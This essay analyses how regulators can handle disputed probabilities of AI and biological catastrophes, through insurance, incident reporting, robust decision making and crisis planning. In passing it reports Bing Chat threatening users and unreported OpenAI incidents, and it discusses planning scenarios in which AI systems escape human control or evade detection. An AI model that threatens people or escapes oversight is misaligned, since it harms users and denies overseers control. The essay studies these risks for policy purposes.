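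The AI Office could more easily show that the developer had been careless or dishonest. It might find that the developer gave no reasons for its estimate, left out a test in which its unfinished model came close to the third tier, or had internal plans in which managers were 95% sure of reaching that tier by June. The developer must also use its best efforts to collect information for these estimates, so a company that didn't try to collect any would be in breach even if its guess was correct. A missed date is a much weaker ground for complaint, because a recital to the code describes information about future developments as "subject to change".

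One clause requires the developer, when setting its safety margin, to consider the uncertainty in its assessments, including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". If the developer's last five timelines had all been too slow, the AI Office could argue that it needs a wider margin. The developer might reply that a timeline is not a risk assessment, and the clause's wording allows that interpretation.

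The AI Office would also need staff who know enough to challenge the forecast. In July 2025 the experts who had led the drafting warned that the office had few staff and that they constantly faced urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development. They recommended a foresight unit. Without one, the office would have to judge the developer's timeline mostly from evidence the developer chose to send.

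## Ways to regulate without an agreed probability

A regulator that can't check a developer's forecast might prefer a rule that doesn't depend on one. Researchers have proposed several such rules for dangerous biology and advanced AI. Each lets the regulator avoid at least one disputed judgement, such as how likely a disaster is or how much good the work will do, but none lets it avoid them all. The rules also suit different kinds of harm.

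### Charging for the risk

*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposes that whoever creates a risk should pay for it in advance. The scientists who already review grant applications would judge the benefits of the research, because Gryphon Scientific had put numbers on flu accidents but not on those benefits. Risk specialists would put a price on the danger to the public, and the funder would add it to the project's cost. A $1 million project with a risk price of $5 million would then have to be as promising as other projects that cost $6 million.

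This scheme requires someone to set the price, but not to estimate how many lives the research will save. The government could either commission a risk assessment and charge a fee, or make laboratories strictly liable for any accident, even without negligence, and require them to buy insurance. Strict liability would cover accidents where negligence cannot be proved. After a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright in England, which began with badly maintained drains, prosecutors could not show that any particular party had been negligent, and farmers, consumers and the government bore the cost.

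The basic insurance premium is the annual probability of a claim multiplied by the payout. Suppose a laboratory must buy $10 billion of cover, and experts put the probability that its work causes a pandemic between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year. That is a 200-fold range, as wide as the one among the epidemic forecasters. The premium could then be anywhere from $50,000 to $10 million a year. An insurer that gave the two ends equal weight would charge about $5 million.

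Farquhar and colleagues favour insurance because an insurer that misjudges the risk loses money, whereas an agency that sets a fee does not. But if competing insurers believe different experts, the most optimistic insurer will offer the cheapest policy and win the business. Farquhar and colleagues expect insurers to know about this "winner's curse" and avoid very low premiums. An insurer that charged far too little could go decades without finding out, because even if the highest estimate is right, one laboratory would cause a pandemic only once in 1,000 years on average. Insurers may also decline to offer cover, because modelling the risk could cost more than they would earn from so small a market.

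The size of the possible loss is a bigger problem for insurance than the experts' disagreement about its probability. Suppose a pandemic would do $10 trillion of damage. Full cover would cost between $50 million a year on the optimists' estimate and $10 billion on the pessimists', but no insurer could pay such a claim. Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggest a legal cap on liability. With a cap of $10 billion, the laboratory would pay at most $10 million a year even on the pessimists' estimate, which is less than full cover would cost on the optimists'. Politicians would have to choose the cap, and at this level it would lower the price a thousandfold, a larger effect than the experts' disagreement has.

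An insurer with $1 billion could also promise to pay $10 billion, collect the premiums and go bankrupt when the claim arrived. Farquhar and colleagues mention catastrophe bonds, whose investors put up the money beforehand and lose it if the disaster happens. Investors would want to be paid for this, and an extra 2% a year on $10 billion would raise the premium by $200 million. The premium would then be about $200 million at the low end of the range and $210 million at the high end, so a laboratory would save little by becoming safer. If 100 laboratories shared one bond, the extra cost would fall to $2 million each, and safety would again make a noticeable difference to the premium.

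The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its amendments set a compromise for the American nuclear industry. Operators are liable without proof of negligence, must buy as much insurance as insurers will sell, and must jointly cover more than $10 billion beyond that. They don't have to set aside money for the joint coverage in advance, which Farquhar and colleagues regard as a large uninsured risk.

Liability works poorly for deliberate misuse, because a victim would have to prove that the attacker relied on a particular laboratory's paper. A government fee could cover misuse, but to set it, officials would have to estimate how many people might attempt an attack.

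### Requiring evidence before restrictions

Insurance can also discourage laboratories from reporting accidents if doing so raises their premiums. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding such increases, although premiums would then reflect the risk less accurately. A more direct way to find out about accidents is to require laboratories by law to report them.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, recommend "process" rules for AI, which govern how developers work. They distinguish these from "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems. In food law, a nutrition label requirement is a process rule and a ban on an ingredient is a substantive one. Casper et al. accept that ignorance about a risk can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce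 the missing evidence.

One paper lists 15 measures, including registration of advanced models, risk assessments by the developer and by outsiders, incident reports, and protection for whistleblowers. By its count, only one of the 15, a government AI institute, was fully in place in the United States in February 2025. California has since required some of the others.

Without such duties, companies choose what the public learns. Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI search assistant, threatened some users in early 2023, and Microsoft never published a report on the causes. Companies also have a reason not to investigate, since lawyers commonly advise them against writing down dangers that an opponent could use in court. Casper and colleagues would require the documents from every developer and let courts compare one company's precautions with its competitors'.

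A regulator can impose these duties without deciding how likely a catastrophe is. It still has to decide whom they cover, but mistakes do little harm. Casper and colleagues defend using compute limits to make that decision, because a harmless model that exceeds the limit only causes some extra paperwork.

Reports are most useful when small failures are much more common than disasters. Suppose there are 100 laboratories like the insured one, and one in every 100 serious near misses leads to a pandemic. If the annual probability of a pandemic is 1 in 1,000 per laboratory, the 100 laboratories will have about ten near misses a year. If it is 1 in 200,000, they will have about one every 20 years. One year of honest reports could therefore show which end of the range is closer to the truth. But this inference depends on the assumed 1 in 100, which experts could also disagree about.

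It also depends on honest reports. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), says that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the duty to report is legally unclear.

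Critics of process rules fear that these rules will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. The reply is fair, but their proposal leaves open how much evidence is enough. They describe how tobacco companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. A government could collect reports on AI for just as long without acting on them, unless it said in advance which findings would trigger a restriction, as developers do in their if-then commitments.

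### Policies that hold up in many futures

Robust decision making lets a regulator choose a policy without estimating how likely each future is. An analyst looks for a policy with acceptable results in as many plausible futures as possible. She lists the policies, decides what result would be acceptable, and creates a set of futures by combining different values of the uncertain quantities. She then calculates how each policy would do in each future, looks for the conditions under which the most promising one fails, changes it to deal with them, and repeats the test. Governments have used related methods for American defence planning and Dutch flood protection.

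In an invented example, a regulator wants to reduce the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic that would do $1 trillion of damage. It could make no new rule, require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, or limit what AI models may do. Screening costs $100 million a year and might cut the risk by half or only by a tenth. Limits on models cost $3 billion a year and cut the risk by 80%. The regulator uses the forecasters' lower quartile, median and upper quartile as estimates of the annual probability of the epidemic without new rules. The table shows each policy's yearly cost plus the remaining expected damage, in billions of dollars.

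| Annual probability | Screening cuts risk by | No new rule | Screening | Limits on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | Half | 0.05 | 0.13 | 3.01 |
| 0.005% | A tenth | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3.01 |
| 0.3% | Half | 3.0 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.3% | A tenth | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 1% | Half | 10.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 1% | A tenth | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.0 |

Suppose the regulator accepts any policy that costs at most $1 billion more than the cheapest one in the same future. Screening meets this standard in five of the six futures, and the other two policies meet it in three each. Screening misses the standard only when the risk is high and screening works badly. The regulator could therefore start with screening, test it every year, and switch to limits on models if the tests show that screening works badly.

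This plan deals with the last row of the table but creates a problem in the second row. If screening works badly and the risk is only 0.005%, the regulator will spend $3 billion a year to prevent $40 million of expected damage. Tests can't show which probability is right. The method still helps, because the regulator can begin screening now and will need to settle the argument about probability only if tests show that screening works badly.

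The result also depends on choices that can look like technical details. With a tolerance of $50 million instead of $1 billion, each of the three policies would pass in exactly two futures. An analyst who added 20 more futures with a probability near 0.005% could make the case for doing nothing look overwhelming. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that if the analyst gives the scenarios no explicit weights, the choice of scenarios becomes the weighting.

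### Preparing to respond

Mengesha and colleagues apply the same principles to emergencies. The capabilities in their title are those of governments, such as the ability to cut off a dangerous system's computing power. They argue that officials can work out what a response would require much more easily than they can rank disasters by likelihood. A flu pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Britain's national security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years, so they need a probability even to decide what to plan for.

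The planners start with a varied set of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues use four classes: AI systems that escape human control, AI-assisted concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class they vary three features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit every combination. They then ask whether each government capability would be relevant in each scenario, whether officials could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects. Finally, the government chooses a decision rule, such as favouring capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire.

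In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so its findings are only illustrative. Twelve of the 13 needed preparation before a crisis. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. The ranking changed when the team counted only capabilities that would stop a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that test in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing an AI system already in use.

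Responding to some scenarios in which AI escaped control required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each had an independent 90% chance of being ready, all 12 would be ready only 28% of the time. A government that prepares half of the capabilities may therefore get much less than half the protection.

This kind of planning lets officials prepare without agreeing on which disaster is most likely. They still have to judge how well untried measures would work, and the ratings don't show how much to spend. Assigning a lead agency to each kind of crisis costs so little that a government hardly needs a probability estimate to justify it, but a large emergency service is harder to justify without an estimate. A response also begins after something has gone wrong, so it can slow an epidemic but can't save the people who die before anyone notices it.

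### Keeping options open

A government can also prepare to regulate. *Radical Optionality*, a 2026 LawAI essay by Winter and Bullock, advises governments to avoid heavy restrictions on AI for now but to build the ability to impose them quickly. It recommends expert staff, powers to collect information, government testing of new models, secure channels for whistleblowers, and legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute. Winter and Bullock think these measures would cost taxpayers money but hardly burden companies.

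Winter and Bullock reject leaving AI to the market, because competition encourages companies to spend too little on safety. They also reject strict precaution, partly because people who don't understand a risk don't know what to restrict. They consider forecasts a poor basis for fixed rules, and give the example of solar power. For more than a decade, forecasters expected its growth to level off or decline, while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year.

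Keeping options open postpones the decision to restrict, but it also has a break-even probability. Suppose the extra staff and powers cost $100 million a year for ten years, or $1 billion in total. They would let the government limit AI models two years sooner if clear evidence showed that the annual risk of the $1 trillion epidemic was 1%. In the table above, limits on models save $5 billion a year at that risk compared with no new rule, so acting two years sooner saves $10 billion. The preparations are worth their cost if the chance of such evidence appearing within the ten years is more than 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% would reject the spending unless the staff were useful for other things.

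Winter and Bullock avoid this calculation by arguing that the stakes justify almost anything governments can do to improve the odds even slightly. That argument goes too far, because it would also justify the strict limits they oppose. Their case is stronger when it is based on the low cost of the measures and the years needed to hire experts and write good law.

An option also has no value if the government never uses it. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Bullock discussed concerns that the approach is convenient for industry and that politicians may lack the will to act. Companies that support preparation now may oppose the restriction later. The approach also fails if a disaster is the first clear evidence of danger.

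### Writing the scenario before estimating its probability

All these methods leave out disasters that nobody has imagined. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to find more of them, which has six steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed account of one imaginary catastrophe.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate its probability and the damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters revise their estimates for real events as these occur.
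4. The agency combines all the estimates into an overall figure for the risk.
5. It publishes the account and the figure.
6. It writes a new account and starts again.

Carpenter and colleagues want some people to write the scenarios and others to estimate their probabilities. Someone who has spent a month writing a frightening scenario may come to believe it, while an underwriter who had no part in writing it can give it a probability close to zero. They also hope to counter the habit of treating the worst event so far as the worst possible.

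The closest existing model is the US government's terrorism insurance programme, which sends insurers a detailed description of an imaginary attack and asks what they would have to pay. This is a good precedent for estimating damage, because insurers know which buildings and workers they cover. But it mainly collects loss estimates, so it is little help as a precedent for the harder task of estimating how likely an attack is.

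Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how much risk an analyst misses if she ignores imagined disasters. If the underwriters estimate that such disasters cause $1 billion of expected damage a year, and an analyst who thinks about them only casually counts 30% of it, then according to the model she underestimates the risk by $700 million. The calculation treats the underwriters' figure as the benchmark and assumes that their errors about damage average out to zero. If their probabilities are ten times too high, the true figure is $100 million, and the casual analyst's $300 million is closer than their $1 billion.

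The procedure is therefore better at discovering possible harms than at settling arguments about known ones. On AI-assisted epidemics, for example, underwriters have no better data on attackers than the experts who already disagree. A detailed scenario is still useful, whatever its probability, because it can show where somebody could interrupt the chain of events. Carpenter and colleagues warn that published scenarios might also help attackers, or AI systems trying to avoid detection, so the agency might have to keep some scenarios secret.

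### Learning from harm

Howell thinks some harm from generative AI is inevitable while society learns about it, because developers build these systems to produce endless variety and people use them in unpredictable ways. She therefore prefers rules for particular uses, along with ways to compensate people who are harmed, including insurance. A medical regulator might write rules for a chatbot that advises on drug doses while other officials dealt with one that helps people fill in tax forms, and neither would need to estimate the overall risk from AI.

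Howell's example of premature regulation, in *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?*, is the rule that a man with a red flag had to walk ahead of each early motor car. The rule warned other people on the road, but it kept cars at walking pace, when their main advantage was that they could go faster than a horse.

Howell's approach works well when harms are small and frequent. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in 1 in 10,000 conversations and patients have a million conversations a month, about 100 cases will occur in the first month. Officials can investigate them, compensate the victims and correct the rule. Officials still need to prove what caused each injury and decide who should pay, but courts have long experience with both.

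If an epidemic has an annual probability of 1%, regulators would wait 100 years on average to learn from the first one, which might kill a million people. Nobody could compensate the dead, and even Carpenter and Ezell, who favour gradual learning, would consider stricter rules for such harms. Casper and colleagues add that a good safety record can mislead people before a disaster, as the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it. The motor car is a poor guide because a crash didn't endanger people in other countries.

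### Reversible harms and early warnings

Which of these approaches fits a hazard depends largely on whether people can repair the harm or compensate for it, and whether useful evidence can arrive before the harm occurs.

| | Evidence can arrive first | Harm may come without warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible harm** | Use-specific rules, corrected as cases appear | Liability, insurance and emergency response |
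| **Irreversible harm** | Duties to test and report, with restrictions ready for use | Prevention, with emergency response as a backup |

A chatbot that makes mistakes in tax returns belongs in the top left of the table, because testers can find many of its errors before release and the victims can get their money back. An AI failure that stops a supermarket chain's deliveries for a day might come without warning, but an insurer could cover the losses. Robust decision making can help a regulator compare policies for hazards in any of the table's four cells, and invented scenarios can show that officials have put a hazard in the wrong one.

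AI-assisted epidemics belong mostly in the bottom left. Tests can show that models are becoming more useful to beginners before anyone uses one to cause an epidemic, which gives governments time to act if they have already built the means. The warning is incomplete because the tests can't show how many people would attempt an attack.

An experiment with an altered virus might create one that could cause a pandemic. If the virus escapes before researchers have learned how well it spreads, the first good evidence of its danger may be the outbreak. Insurance could pay for only a small part of the loss, and regulators could use reports of earlier accidents to estimate how often viruses escape, but not what this one would do. A regulator could require a safer version of the experiment, as biologists did with weakened bacteria in the 1970s. If no safer version would answer the scientific question,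 the regulator has to approve or refuse the experiment while experts still disagree about the risk.
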